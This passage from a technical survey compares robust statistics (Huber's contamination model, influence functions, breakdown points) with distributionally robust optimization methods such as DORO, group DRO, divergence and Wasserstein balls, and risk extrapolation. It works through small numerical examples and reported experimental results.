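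With 5 percent contamination, the median's standard error falls below its maximum possible bias of 0.066 at about 400 observations. In larger samples, bias can matter more than variance, but Huber's theorem excludes this bias by assuming symmetry. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) dropped that assumption in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They worked with full neighbourhoods, which include asymmetric distributions, and looked for M-estimators that minimize a combined measure of asymptotic bias and variance.

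### Influence, breakdown and continuity

Frank Hampel approached robustness differently, by treating an estimator as a function of the distribution and studying how that function changes. Write T(P) for the value on which the estimate settles when the data come from P, and Δ_x for the distribution that always gives the value x. The influence function is

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)P + tΔ_x) − T(P)] / t as t → 0.

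*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For the mean, the curve is x minus the mean of P, which is unbounded. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is 1.25 for every x above zero and −1.25 for every x below. For the Huber estimator, it is ψ₀(x)/(2Φ(k) − 1), which never exceeds 1.67 in absolute value when k = 1.4.

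An estimator is insensitive in this sense if a tiny share of contamination, wherever it lies, shifts the limiting estimate by at most a fixed multiple of that share. Multiplying the contaminated share ε by the largest influence approximates the worst-case bias. For the median with ε = 0.05, the product is 0.063, close to the exact 0.066. Hampel also looked for the estimator with the lowest variance on clean data among those whose influence stays within a given limit. Loh shows that, for the centre of a normal distribution, this is again the Huber estimator, although the argument uses neither nature nor a least favourable distribution.

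A derivative describes only small changes, so robust statistics also uses the breakdown point, which Blanchet and colleagues define as the smallest share of the sample whose corruption can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. It is 1/n for the mean, since corrupting one value is enough, and about one half for the median. The Huber estimator with a known standard deviation also reaches about one half, because a bad observation adds at most k in absolute value to the sum that the estimator sets to zero, and a good observation can offset it. Loh instead defines the breakdown point as the largest share that can be corrupted without making the estimate arbitrarily bad, which is 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five numbers.

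A high breakdown point only ensures that the estimate stays within some bounds. With 40 percent contamination on one side, the median of a standard normal distribution has not broken down, but its bias is 0.97 standard deviations. Huber considers it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to uncritically use a method whose breakdown point is below 5 percent.

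Hampel's third concept is closest to ordinary continuity. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, measures how far apart two distributions are with the Prokhorov distance. This distance is at most δ if one can turn the first distribution into the second by moving a share δ of the probability anywhere and the rest by no more than δ. A small distance therefore allows for gross errors in a few observations as well as rounding errors in all of them. An estimator is qualitatively robust at P₀ if a small enough change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the whole distribution of the estimate, including its centre and spread, at every sample size.

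The sample mean fails this test at every P₀, because moving even a minute share of the probability far enough away shifts the mean by any amount. The median passes if P₀ has a unique median. Tukey later preferred to ask whether an estimate changes little when the sample changes little, a property he called resistance. Huber notes that, by a theorem of Hampel's, resistance and robustness are equivalent for most practical purposes.

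### Estimating many quantities at once

Contamination can do more harm when there are many quantities to estimate. Suppose that each observation consists of d independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1, and we want to estimate all d means. The simplest robust method takes the median of each measurement separately. If 5 percent of the observations lie far out in every measurement, each median is off by 0.066. For d = 100, the combined estimate is then off by 0.66 in Euclidean distance.

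Better methods exist in principle. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* gives a lower bound on the squared error of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. Tukey's median, which generalizes the ordinary median, attains this rate, so the part of the error due to contamination need not grow with d. It is the point that maximizes the smallest share of the data lying on one side of a plane through it. Computing it is NP-hard, and no fast exact method is known for large d.

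Blanchet and colleagues credit Diakonikolas and co-workers (2017 and 2019) with the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension d, even under adaptive contamination. One of these algorithms filters the data repeatedly, using the fact that a small group of outliers can shift the mean far only if it also increases the variance in some direction. The algorithm finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is close to 1, as expected for clean data, the algorithm returns the mean. Otherwise, it removes points that lie far out in that direction and starts again. The guarantee requires that deleting any small share of the clean data would barely change their mean or their variance in any direction. Sufficiently large normal samples have this property with high probability.

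Regression has a limit of its own. Donoho and Montanari study Huber's estimator when the number of observations n and the number of coefficients p both grow and their ratio n/p approaches m. The predictors are normal, and the statistician may use any threshold. If I* is the Fisher information of Huber's least favourable distribution, the smallest worst-case variance per coefficient is

1 / (I* − 1/m),

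provided that I* exceeds 1/m. Otherwise it is infinite. For a single location, by contrast, the corresponding value is 1/I*, which is finite for every share of contamination below 100 percent.

With two observations per coefficient, the variance becomes infinite at 19.2 percent contamination. Donoho and Montanari simulated this case with 500 observations and 250 coefficients, placing the contaminating errors at equal distances above and below zero. At 5 percent contamination, the standard error was 1.87 at a distance of 5 and 1.84 at a distance of 100. At 18.75 percent, just below the limit, the same increase in distance raised the standard error from 3.5 to 37.9. More data per coefficient restores protection against contamination. At 5 percent contamination, the worst-case variance is 3.38 with two observations per coefficient and 1.68 with five, the minimum that Huber quoted from crystallographers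 in 1972.

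## Where the two kinds of robustness agree and conflict

Huber's theorem and the worst-case criterion both give a guarantee that holds for even the worst distribution in a set. Huber's set contains the contaminated versions of a normal distribution, and his guarantee limits the variance of an estimate. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the set contains distributions that a predictor may be used on, and the guarantee limits its expected loss. Researchers call both approaches "robust." Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, lists them among several meanings of the word and uses it loosely for any model that still performs well in new settings. Yet the two approaches can treat the same observation in opposite ways.

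### Errors before the decision and changes after it

Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by timing. Suppose that a hospital's patients follow a distribution P₀ and that a clerk mistypes some of their records. An analyst fits a predictor to the records, and doctors later use it at another hospital. The typing errors come before the analyst's decision, and the change of hospital comes after it. Robust statistics deals with the typing errors. Its target is P₀, although the data do not quite come from P₀. DRO deals with the change of hospital, so it takes the data as clean and aims at whatever distribution comes next. (It can also guard against overfitting, because a finite sample differs from the distribution behind it.)

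The DRO problem is

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝓑(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)],

while the problem that Blanchet and colleagues associate with robust statistics is

min_θ min_{Q ∈ 𝓡(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

Z is one observation, such as a pair (X, Y), and θ is the statistician's choice, either an estimate or the parameters of a predictor. The loss is ℓ(θ, Z), and E_Q is its expectation when Z has distribution Q. P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations probability 1/n. The ambiguity set 𝓑(P̂) contains the distributions that may hold after the decision. The rectification set 𝓡(P̂) contains the distributions the data may have had before contamination.

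A simple rectification set lets the statistician delete a share ε of the observations and weight the rest equally. For a given θ, the inner minimum is then reached by deleting the observations with the highest losses. The set has to be small because, if it contained every reweighting of the data, all the weight could go to a single observation, and any observation would fit perfectly as an estimate of the centre.

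Blanchet and colleagues justify this optimism by the order of moves. In robust statistics, the adversary contaminates the data before seeing the estimate, and the statistician can then try to correct for the contamination. In DRO, the statistician chooses a predictor first, and the adversary then picks the worst distribution for it. They therefore describe robust statistics as a max-min game and DRO as a min-max game.

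### How a min-min method can meet a minimax standard

Huber's theorem also minimizes a maximum, as DRO does, but his adversary chooses how to contaminate the data, and the quantity being minimized is how much the estimate varies around the clean centre in the worst case. The theorem is about which procedure to choose before any data arrive, while the min-min formula is used to compute an estimate from data already in hand. That estimate can still be the best one by a minimax standard.

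Huber's own estimator shows how. His loss can be written as

ρ₀(t) = min_s [(t − s)²/2 + k|s|].

When |t| is at most k, the best correction s is zero. Beyond k, it pays to move t back to k or −k at a price of k per unit. The Huber estimate therefore minimizes

Σ[(xᵢ − sᵢ − T)²/2 + k|sᵢ|]

over the centre T and all the corrections sᵢ together. In the earlier example with the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 50, and k = 1.4, the method corrects 50 to 1.5. The mean of the corrected data is 0.1, the Huber estimate. The corrections carry a price here instead of having to stay within a fixed set, but the method is just as optimistic, because it repairs the data in whatever way helps the fit most.

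Huber's game has a saddle point, so its value does not depend on whether the statistician or the adversary commits first. With 5 percent contamination, the variance is 1.26 in either order. A min-max theorem and a max-min description of this game are therefore compatible.

Blanchet and colleagues also give a more general result, for estimating the mean of a distribution in d dimensions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The contaminated distribution may differ from the clean one by a total variation distance of up to ε. Their rectification set contains distributions near the data whose mean hardly changes if one deletes a small share of the probability. With probability at least 1 − 3η, the min-min estimate is within

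Cσ[ε√log(1/ε) + √((d + log(1/η))/n)]

of the true mean, where σ measures the spread of the clean data and C is a constant. In its dependence on ε, d and n, this matches the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee against the worst contamination. Blanchet and colleagues leave open how far such optimality extends to other kinds of contamination, such as small changes to every observation.

### Six numbers and two answers

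To illustrate the conflict, the table compares three single-number summaries of the data −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 50.

| Method | Estimate | Mean squared error on the first five numbers | Squared error at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2,495 |
| Mean | 8.35 | 69.4 | 1,735 |
| Smallest maximum squared error | 24.9 | 619 | 630 |

The last estimate, 24.9, is the midpoint of −0.2 and 50, and the other four observations don't affect it. It is the DRO solution when the ambiguity set contains every reweighting of the six observations. The adversary's worst choice puts half the weight on −0.2 and half on 50, and the estimate is the mean under those weights.

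The median is a min-min solution. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result of Jiang and Xie, who minimize Σωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)² over the estimate θ and positive weights ωᵢ whose reciprocals add up to n². The weights need not sum to one, so this is slightly more general than the formula above. For a given θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|, so the problem becomes minimizing the sum of those distances, which the median does. At θ = 0.05, the observation 50 gets about a thousandth of the weight of 0 or 0.1.

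Which answer is right depends on what produced the 50. Suppose the numbers are a machine's temperatures, measured in degrees from its normal level. If the sensor failed once and recorded 50 by mistake, the true temperature is close to zero and the median is the better estimate. An estimate of 24.9 would be wrong by almost 25 degrees because of one faulty reading.

But perhaps the cooling sometimes fails and the machine really becomes 50 degrees hotter. If an engineer must choose one fixed setting for all states of the machine, and the damage grows with the squared error, a setting of 24.9 keeps the largest loss at 630. The median would allow a loss of 2,495 each time the cooling failed. If failures make up one sixth of the cases and only the total damage matters, the mean is better than either. If an input revealed whether the cooling was working, the compromise would be unnecessary, because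 a predictor could answer about 0 when the cooling works and about 50 when it fails.

The six numbers are the same in all these cases, so the engineer can't choose between the answers from the numbers alone and has to know something about sensors and cooling systems.

### Trimming before taking the worst case

Data sets often contain both wrong labels and a minority group on which an ordinary predictor does badly. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches for data without group labels. It builds on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of observations with the highest losses. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, no group's risk can exceed the CVaR, so reducing the CVaR protects even groups that nobody has identified. But mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so CVaR concentrates on them too.

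DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, removes a share ε of the data before it takes the worst case:

min_θ min_{Q′} max_Q E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

Q′ is what remains after the removal. When the risk is CVaR, Q may concentrate on any share α of Q′. In practice, the algorithm computes the losses in each batch of training examples and drops the highest. It then calculates the DRO risk of the rest and changes the predictor slightly to reduce that risk.

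On the six numbers, minimizing the average of the two largest squared errors gives 24.9. If DORO first removes the number with the largest error, the answer is 0.05, where the combined objective is 0.0625. But this objective has another local minimum at 24.95, where its value is 627.5. The number farthest from 24.95 is −0.2, so DORO removes it and keeps 50. An algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps can get stuck there. Blanchet and colleagues note that min-min problems are typically non-convex, unlike their DRO counterparts.

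Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers explain the poor results of DRO. They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. It has 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, CVaR and a related method, χ²-DRO, had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. Both methods' accuracy also jumped up and down during training, although the losses they minimized fell steadily.

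The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20 percent of the labels in this reduced set, ERM performed only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

The flipped labels are the better evidence because they are known to differ from the recorded ones. The 1,000 deleted examples were hard for ERM to predict, but some may have been correct records of unusual people. Deleting hard examples makes a data set easier to fit whether or not they are errors.

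The main experiments added two larger data sets, each with 16 overlapping groups. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, and the CivilComments task is to recognize toxic comments. Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.31 / 68.83 | 95.01 / 53.94 | 92.04 / 64.62 |
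| CVaR | 68.52 / 68.22 | 82.83 / 66.44 | 89.11 / 63.90 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.38 / 69.11 | 92.91 / 72.17 | 90.45 / 68.00 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.93 / 67.32 | 83.85 / 67.76 | 90.08 / 65.55 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.62 / 69.22 | 82.18 / 68.33 | 90.11 / 67.19 |

Trimming helped most when combined with CVaR on CelebA, where it raised average accuracy by 10 percentage points and worst-group accuracy by almost 6. Zhai and colleagues state that DORO improves both accuracies on all three data sets, but with χ²-DRO on CelebA, average accuracy fell by 1.67 points and worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.57, a gain well within the uncertainty of the results. On COMPAS, the differences between all the methods are small.

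DORO also made training steadier, though not as steady as with ERM. For CVaR on CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.53 to 4.03 points, compared with 0.73 for ERM.

These results still relied on group labels. Zhai and colleagues used labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training, and they picked the α and ε that gave the best worst-group accuracy. They tried several ways to select a model without group labels, found none satisfactory and left the problem open.

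A method that uses only losses cannot distinguish a small group with high losses from contamination. The smallest group in CelebA contains about 0.8 percent of the images, so removing 1 percent could delete the whole group that the method is supposed to protect. When Zhai and colleagues varied ε with α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell with heavier trimming.

Their theory has the same limitation. It bounds the worst group's risk on clean data by three times the DORO risk or by

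(3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)),

whichever is larger. Here α is the share of the smallest group, and σ² bounds the average squared loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.01, the expression is about 38σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives no information unless σ is below about 0.027.

### Treating contamination and shift separately

Another approach is to enlarge the ambiguity set until it contains the clean distribution even if the data are contaminated, so that the worst-case risk over the set bounds the risk under the clean distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) explains why minimizing this bound can still give a bad estimate. The paper studies an earlier method of this kind and shows that, as the allowed shift shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR. In this variant, the adversary discards a share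 ε of the data but keeps the observations with the highest losses, which is the opposite of what a robust estimator does.

Suppose that the statistician suspects one of the six numbers and lets the adversary decide which to discard. The set contains the distribution without 50, but the adversary has no reason to choose it, and always discards the number that fits best and keeps 50. The estimate with the smallest worst-case risk is then 9.96, which is even further from the five numbers other than 50 than the mean is.

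Li and colleagues propose two checks for any combined method. Without a shift, it should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data, and without contamination it should reduce to ordinary DRO. Their own method passes both because it handles the two problems separately. It centres the ambiguity set on the clean distribution P₀ and includes every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. (This distance is the smallest average cost of moving the probability of one distribution to form the other.) For a linear predictor with weights w and certain convex losses, including absolute error and the logistic loss, the worst-case risk when only the inputs shift is

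E_{P₀}[ℓ(w, Z)] + ρζ‖w‖,

where ζ is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the prediction, and ‖w‖ is the length of w if one measures shifts in the inputs by ordinary distance.

With the maximum gone, the problem is to minimize an expected loss plus a penalty on large weights. The expected loss is over clean data, which is not available, so the algorithm replaces an average over the inputs at each step with a robust estimate of a mean, similar to the filtering method described earlier. If a share ε of the training data is corrupted, the worst-case risk of the result is within order √ε of the best possible. This requires roughly d/ε observations, up to logarithmic factors, and inputs whose variance is bounded in every direction. The method does not cover the squared error, which grows so fast that its worst-case risk over such a set is infinite.

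Li and colleagues also criticize DORO because no one has proved that its algorithm comes close to the predictor that the theory describes. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, nevertheless build on the idea of trimming before taking the worst case and apply it to predicting how long patients survive. In the standard Cox model, the loss for one patient depends on the other patients still under observation, so one cannot simply sort patients by their individual losses. Their algorithm instead adjusts two sets of weights step by step. One limits the influence of suspected outliers, and the other concentrates on the patients who are hardest to predict within those limits.

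Kim and colleagues ran a simulation in which 90 percent of the training data came from one group, 8 percent from another and 2 percent from outliers. They scored each method on the group where it did worse, using the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and an ordinary Cox model reached about 0.55. Optimizing for the worst case without trimming produced scores that fluctuated widely during training. With trimming at ε = 0.05, the scores stabilized near 0.70.

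Kim and colleagues also corrupted a small share of the survival times in real breast cancer data. With linear models, the worst-group score was 0.501 for a standard Cox model, 0.562 for one designed to resist outliers, 0.574 for DRO and 0.613 for the combined method. On a second data set, the combined method scored 0.631 and DRO 0.626, a negligible difference given that scores varied by about 0.04 between runs. The combined method also predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the other methods on that data set.

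### Is low worst-case risk a form of insensitivity?

Minimizing worst-case risk provides robustness in one sense, because it limits the expected loss in every environment of the family. The connection is more direct for the Wasserstein set, where the penalty ρζ‖w‖ added to the clean risk measures how strongly the loss can respond to a shift in the inputs. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and ζ = 1. A predictor with a clean risk of 0.3 and weights of length 5 has a worst-case risk of 0.8. Another, with a clean risk of 0.5 and weights of length 1, has a worst-case risk of 0.6. The criterion selects the second predictor, which is less accurate on clean data but less sensitive to shifts.

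Risk that is limited can still vary between environments. In the linear example, the best linear predictor for β between 10 and 20 has a risk of 0.024 at β = 15 and 0.204, about eight times as much, at both ends of the interval. The constant prediction 0 has the same risk for every β, but that risk is 2, much higher than the linear predictor's risk anywhere in the interval.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, describes a setting in which the relation between the two properties is exact. An observed variable A, such as a label for the environment, shifts the inputs, the outcome and possibly some hidden variables. The model is linear, and all variables have mean zero. For a predictor Xb, one can split the error Y − Xb into a part that A predicts and a remainder. If future shifts can be up to γ times as large as those in the training data, measured by their mean squares,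 the worst-case risk is

E[(remainder)²] + γE[(part predicted by A)²].

The errors have the same distribution under every shift only if the part predicted by A is zero. But for a finite γ, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk may keep some of that part. Suppose one predictor's errors have no part predicted by A and a remainder with mean square 1, while a second predictor's errors have a part predicted by A with mean square 0.1 and a remainder with mean square 0.5. With γ = 4, their worst-case risks are 1 and 0.9, so the criterion selects the second predictor, whose errors change with the environment. It selects the first only when γ exceeds 5. As γ grows without limit, the penalty on any error that A can predict also grows without limit, and the criterion leads to invariance.

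Low worst-case risk also does not keep the fitted predictor stable when the training data change. Changing 50 to 5,000 in the six numbers raises the estimate with the smallest maximum squared error from 24.9 to 2,499.9. This estimate rises by half of any increase in the largest number, while the mean rises by a sixth and the median does not change.

Changing a whole training environment can have a similar effect. If the training environments in the linear example are β = 1 and 20 instead of β = 10 and 20, the weight that ERM gives to X1 rises from 0.185 to 0.622. The weight that minimizes the training maximum rises further, from 0.204 to 0.903.

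This instability arises because the data determine the set of distributions. If the engineer or doctor fixes the set in advance, a faulty observation cannot enlarge it. For β between −20 and 20, for example, the best linear predictor is X1 whatever the training environments are. But someone who does not know that the right coefficient on X1 is 1 still has to estimate it, and contaminated data can distort that estimate.

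## Which distributions the family contains

A set of distributions fixed in advance can be as small as the mixtures of the training environments or as large as all the distributions that interventions on a causal system could produce. Between these are sets of all distributions close to the training data, and what they contain depends heavily on how "close" is defined.

### Mixtures of the training environments

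Suppose that a share λ_e of a program's future patients will resemble those of training hospital e, and that nobody knows the shares. The patients then follow a mixture of the training distributions, and the set of all such mixtures is their convex hull. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the risk under a mixture is

Σ λ_e R_e(f) ≤ max of R_e(f) over the training environments.

The risk on a mixture of training environments is a weighted average of their risks, so it is at most the highest training risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight falls on the environment with the highest risk. The largest risk over the convex hull of the training distributions is therefore the training maximum, for every predictor and every loss. Minimizing this maximum is known as group DRO. Freni and colleagues prove the same equality for regret.

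Arjovsky showed that the solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. This follows from writing the problem as "minimize t subject to R_e(f) ≤ t for every e." Under the usual regularity conditions, there are nonnegative weights, summing to one, for which the weighted gradients of the risks sum to zero at a solution. An environment whose risk is below t gets weight zero, so only the hardest environments contribute to the average, although the others still limit which solutions are possible.

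In the linear example with training environments β = 10 and β = 20, this is the predictor 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 found earlier, which does even worse than ERM at β = −200.

The environment β = 15 is not a mixture of the other two. In a half-and-half mixture, X2 is 10Y plus noise in half of the cases and 20Y plus noise in the rest, never 15Y plus noise. The predictor still has a low risk at β = 15, but only because the risk in this example is a convex function of β. Freni and colleagues give general conditions under which such a bound extends beyond mixtures. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the noise variance is constant, the training maximum also bounds the mean squared error in any environment where the average outcome given X is a weighted average of those in training. If the noise variance differs between environments, the bound can fail because a new environment may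 be noisier.

Group DRO does sometimes find f = X1. Suppose the training environments have β = −1 and β = 20. With weights of 20/21 and 1/21, the average β is zero, X2 is uncorrelated with Y in the mixture, and f = X1 minimizes the weighted risk. Its risk is 1 in both environments, so by Wald's test it also minimizes the training maximum. ERM with equal weights would still give X2 a coefficient of 0.030 and have a risk of about 91 at β = −200. To find f = X1 here, group DRO needs training environments in which β has opposite signs, however small its magnitude.

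### Reweighting the training distribution

Often there is only one training distribution P, or nobody recorded which environment each example came from. A common choice is then a ball, the set of all distributions Q within some distance of P. One type of distance depends on the ratio r(x, y) of the probability under Q to the probability under P:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[g(r(X, Y))],

where g is convex and g(1) = 0. Such distances are called f-divergences, because most authors write f for g. The choice g(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and g(r) = (r − 1)²/2 gives a version of the χ²-divergence.

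The largest risk over a ball of radius ρ is the largest value of E_P[r(X, Y)ℓ(f(X), Y)] over nonnegative weights r that average one and satisfy E_P[g(r)] ≤ ρ. The adversary can only change how common existing cases are, because a case with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When P is the empirical distribution, Q reweights the n training examples.

For example, if ten patients have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the mean loss is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The worst-case risk for the χ²-divergence is the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations, provided that this doesn't require negative weights. With ρ = 0.125, the worst-case risk is 0.40. The adversary gives the patient with a loss of 1 about 2.2 times the normal weight and each patient with no loss 0.625 times the normal weight.

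Conditional value at risk (CVaR), described earlier, is a limiting case in which the weights may take any value between 0 and 1/α. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), Duchi and Namkoong describe the resulting set as all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of P. CVaR also has a form without an adversary:

CVaR_α = min over η of {η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α}.

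To see why, take any number η and any allowed weights r. Since r averages one,

E_P[rℓ] = η + E_P[r(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α.

The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and gives the others the largest allowed weight, so every η gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. The bound is exact if η is the loss that a share α of cases exceed and the adversary puts the full weight 1/α on those cases and none on the rest. If several cases have a loss of exactly η, some of them get part of the weight. For the ten patients and α = 0.2, η = 0.6 gives 0.6 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.8, the average of the two highest losses.

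Duchi and Namkoong derive a similar formula for divergences whose g grows like r^k, with k above 1. Again, only losses above some threshold η count, but the formula raises the excess to the power k/(k − 1) before averaging. A smaller k gives a larger ball at the same radius and more weight to extreme losses, but it also requires more data. For k of at least 2, the excess worst-case risk of the fitted predictor falls roughly as n^(−1/2). For k = 1.5, it falls roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples instead of four. They also prove lower bounds showing that no method can improve substantially on these rates. They leave open how best to choose g and ρ, but as a rule of thumb, they divide the data into five groups by the value of Y and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group.

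### What a divergence ball does in the linear example

Suppose all the training data come from β = 10. The inputs and the outcome are then jointly normal with mean zero, so the error of any linear predictor is also normal with mean zero. An error with a smaller variance is less likely to exceed any given size, so no reweighting can reverse the order of two predictors. Duchi and Namkoong conclude that in such cases least squares minimizes the worst-case risk over every f-divergence ball. Here least squares gives the predictor 0.010X1 + 0.099X2, which has a risk of 0.0099 in training and 865 at β = −200.

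This happens even when the ball contains environments where X2 is useless. The KL divergence of the environment β from the environment 10 is (β − 10)², so a ball of radius 100 contains all β from 0 to 20. Over those environments alone, f = X1 is optimal with a worst-case risk of 1, while least squares has a worst-case risk of 1.99. Over the whole ball, the worst-case risk is 2.04 for least squares and 206 for f = X1, because the ball also contains distributions in which the noise N has a variance of 206, and X1 cannot predict N. Choosing the ball to allow for changes in β therefore also requires protection against noise far larger than any in the example, and this second requirement determines the result.

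A ball can recover something like group DRO if the pooled data contain several populations. Duchi and Namkoong show that when each group follows its own linear model with normal inputs and noise, the predictor that minimizes CVaR approaches the one with the smallest maximum risk over the groups as α approaches zero. This requires no group labels, because the largest errors come mostly from the group where the predictor does worst. With β = 10 and β = 20 pooled, the limiting predictor is 0.204X1 + 0.060X2. The result holds for exact distributions. With a finite sample and a small α, the method effectively uses only a small part of the data.

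### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved a more general negative result for classifiers in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016). If the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, a classifier with a lower error rate under P also has a lower worst-case error over an f-divergence ball, as long as the lower worst-case error is below 1. This is because the adversary can only move weight from correct cases to errors, and how much it gains depends only on how common errors are. For CVaR with α = 0.2, an error rate of 5 percent becomes 25 percent, 10 percent becomes 50 percent, and anything from 20 percent upwards becomes 100 percent, so the order of classifiers stays the same except for ties at 100 percent.

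The ball ignores which environment the errors occur in, as the earlier example of two classifiers shows. In two equally common environments, the first has error rates of 0 and 0.5, and the second has 0.3 in both, so their pooled error rates are 0.25 and 0.3. Any ball around the pooled distribution that distinguishes between them favours the first, while group DRO favours the second. Group DRO can only change the weight of a whole environment, so its result depends on where the errors are.

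In practice, people train classifiers with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that, for many of these losses, minimizing the worst-case loss still gives a classifier with the lowest possible error rate under P, assuming that the true distribution is known and the classifier can be any function. For finite data and restricted models, they prove the weaker result that, if the predictor outputs a single number, any stationary point of the DRO problem is also a stationary point of ordinary ERM with a "steeper" loss, which penalizes large errors more. Training with the steeper loss can produce a different classifier and is more sensitive to outliers, but it still targets the same error rate.

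Despite this theorem, these balls can still be useful for regression, or when the smooth loss itself matters. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the rule that assigns labels. DRO had a higher average loss than ERM with no rotation and a lower one after a large rotation. The simulation doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about error rates, because they measured the hinge loss, which grows with the size of a mistake.

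### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein balls, introduced earlier, allow the adversary to move cases. If every patient's blood pressure reading rises by 0.01 units, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but an f-divergence may be infinite because the old data may contain none of the new readings. This makes Wasserstein balls suitable for adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Arjovsky points out that if an attacker can move each image by at most ε, every distribution the attacker can produce lies within a Wasserstein distance of ε of the original distribution. Allowing new cases makes the computation harder, and Duchi and Namkoong note that convenient reformulations exist only in restricted settings.

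For a linear predictor with weights w and the squared error, there is a simple formula if one measures moves of the inputs by their root-mean-square length. A move of δ changes the prediction by at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ. The adversary does best by moving each case in the direction that increases its error, by a distance proportional to the error it already has. The worst-case risk is then

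(√R(f) + ρ‖w‖)².

With β = 10 as the training environment and ρ = 1, this is 0.040 for the least-squares predictor and 4 for f = X1. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the least-squares weights are small because X2 takes large values. f = X1 is worse at every radius. The comparison also depends on units. Dividing X2 by its standard deviation, about 14, raises the length of the least-squares weight vector from 0.10 to 1.40, and f = X1 is then better than least squares for ρ above 2.2. At those radii, however, the constant prediction 0 is better than both.

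To reach β = −200 from β = 10, the adversary has to move X2 by more than 200 on average. A ball of that size would contain so many other distributions that only predictors close to a constant could do well across it. Arjovsky concludes that assuming closeness is reasonable for adversarial examples but wrong for this example and for cows on beaches, since photographs of sand and grass are far apart in every pixel.

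*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) discusses a method that does not require choosing a radius. The method starts from an acceptable level of loss and requires any excess over it to grow at most in proportion to the distance from the training distribution. The smallest possible constant of proportionality, called the fragility, measures how sensitive the predictor is to a shift. The paper notes that existing DRO theory mostly bounds either the loss without a shift or the worst-case loss over the whole ball, and it instead derives bounds on the loss under a particular shift.

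### Extrapolated mixtures

A family can instead follow the differences between training environments beyond the range of the data. If hospitals differ mainly in how old their patients are, it makes sense to prepare for a hospital with still older patients, and less so for arbitrary changes of the same size. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, do this by allowing mixtures with negative weights. Their method is called REx. For m training environments, the minimax version of its objective is

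max Σ λ_e R_e(f) subject to Σ λ_e = 1 and λ_e ≥ λ_min,

where λ_min can be negative. The maximum is easy to find. The adversary gives every environment the lowest allowed weight and adds what remains to the environment with the highest risk, so the objective is

(1 − mλ_min) max R_e(f) + λ_min Σ R_e(f).

With two environments and λ_min = −1, the objective is twice the higher risk minus the lower one. Setting λ_min = 0 gives group DRO. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, the objective forces all the training risks to be equal, which may raise the risk in an easy environment.

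An extrapolated mixture need not be a real distribution, because negative weights can produce negative probabilities. In the linear example, a weight of 2 on β = 20 and −1 on β = 10 gives an average β of 30 and an average β² of 700. The variance of β would then be 700 − 30² = −200, which is impossible for a real distribution. The mixture still penalizes differences in risk when it doesn't represent an actual environment.

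A simpler version, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks as a penalty. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its objective as

Σ R_e(f) + λ Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

and explains that Krueger and colleagues found it smoother to optimize.

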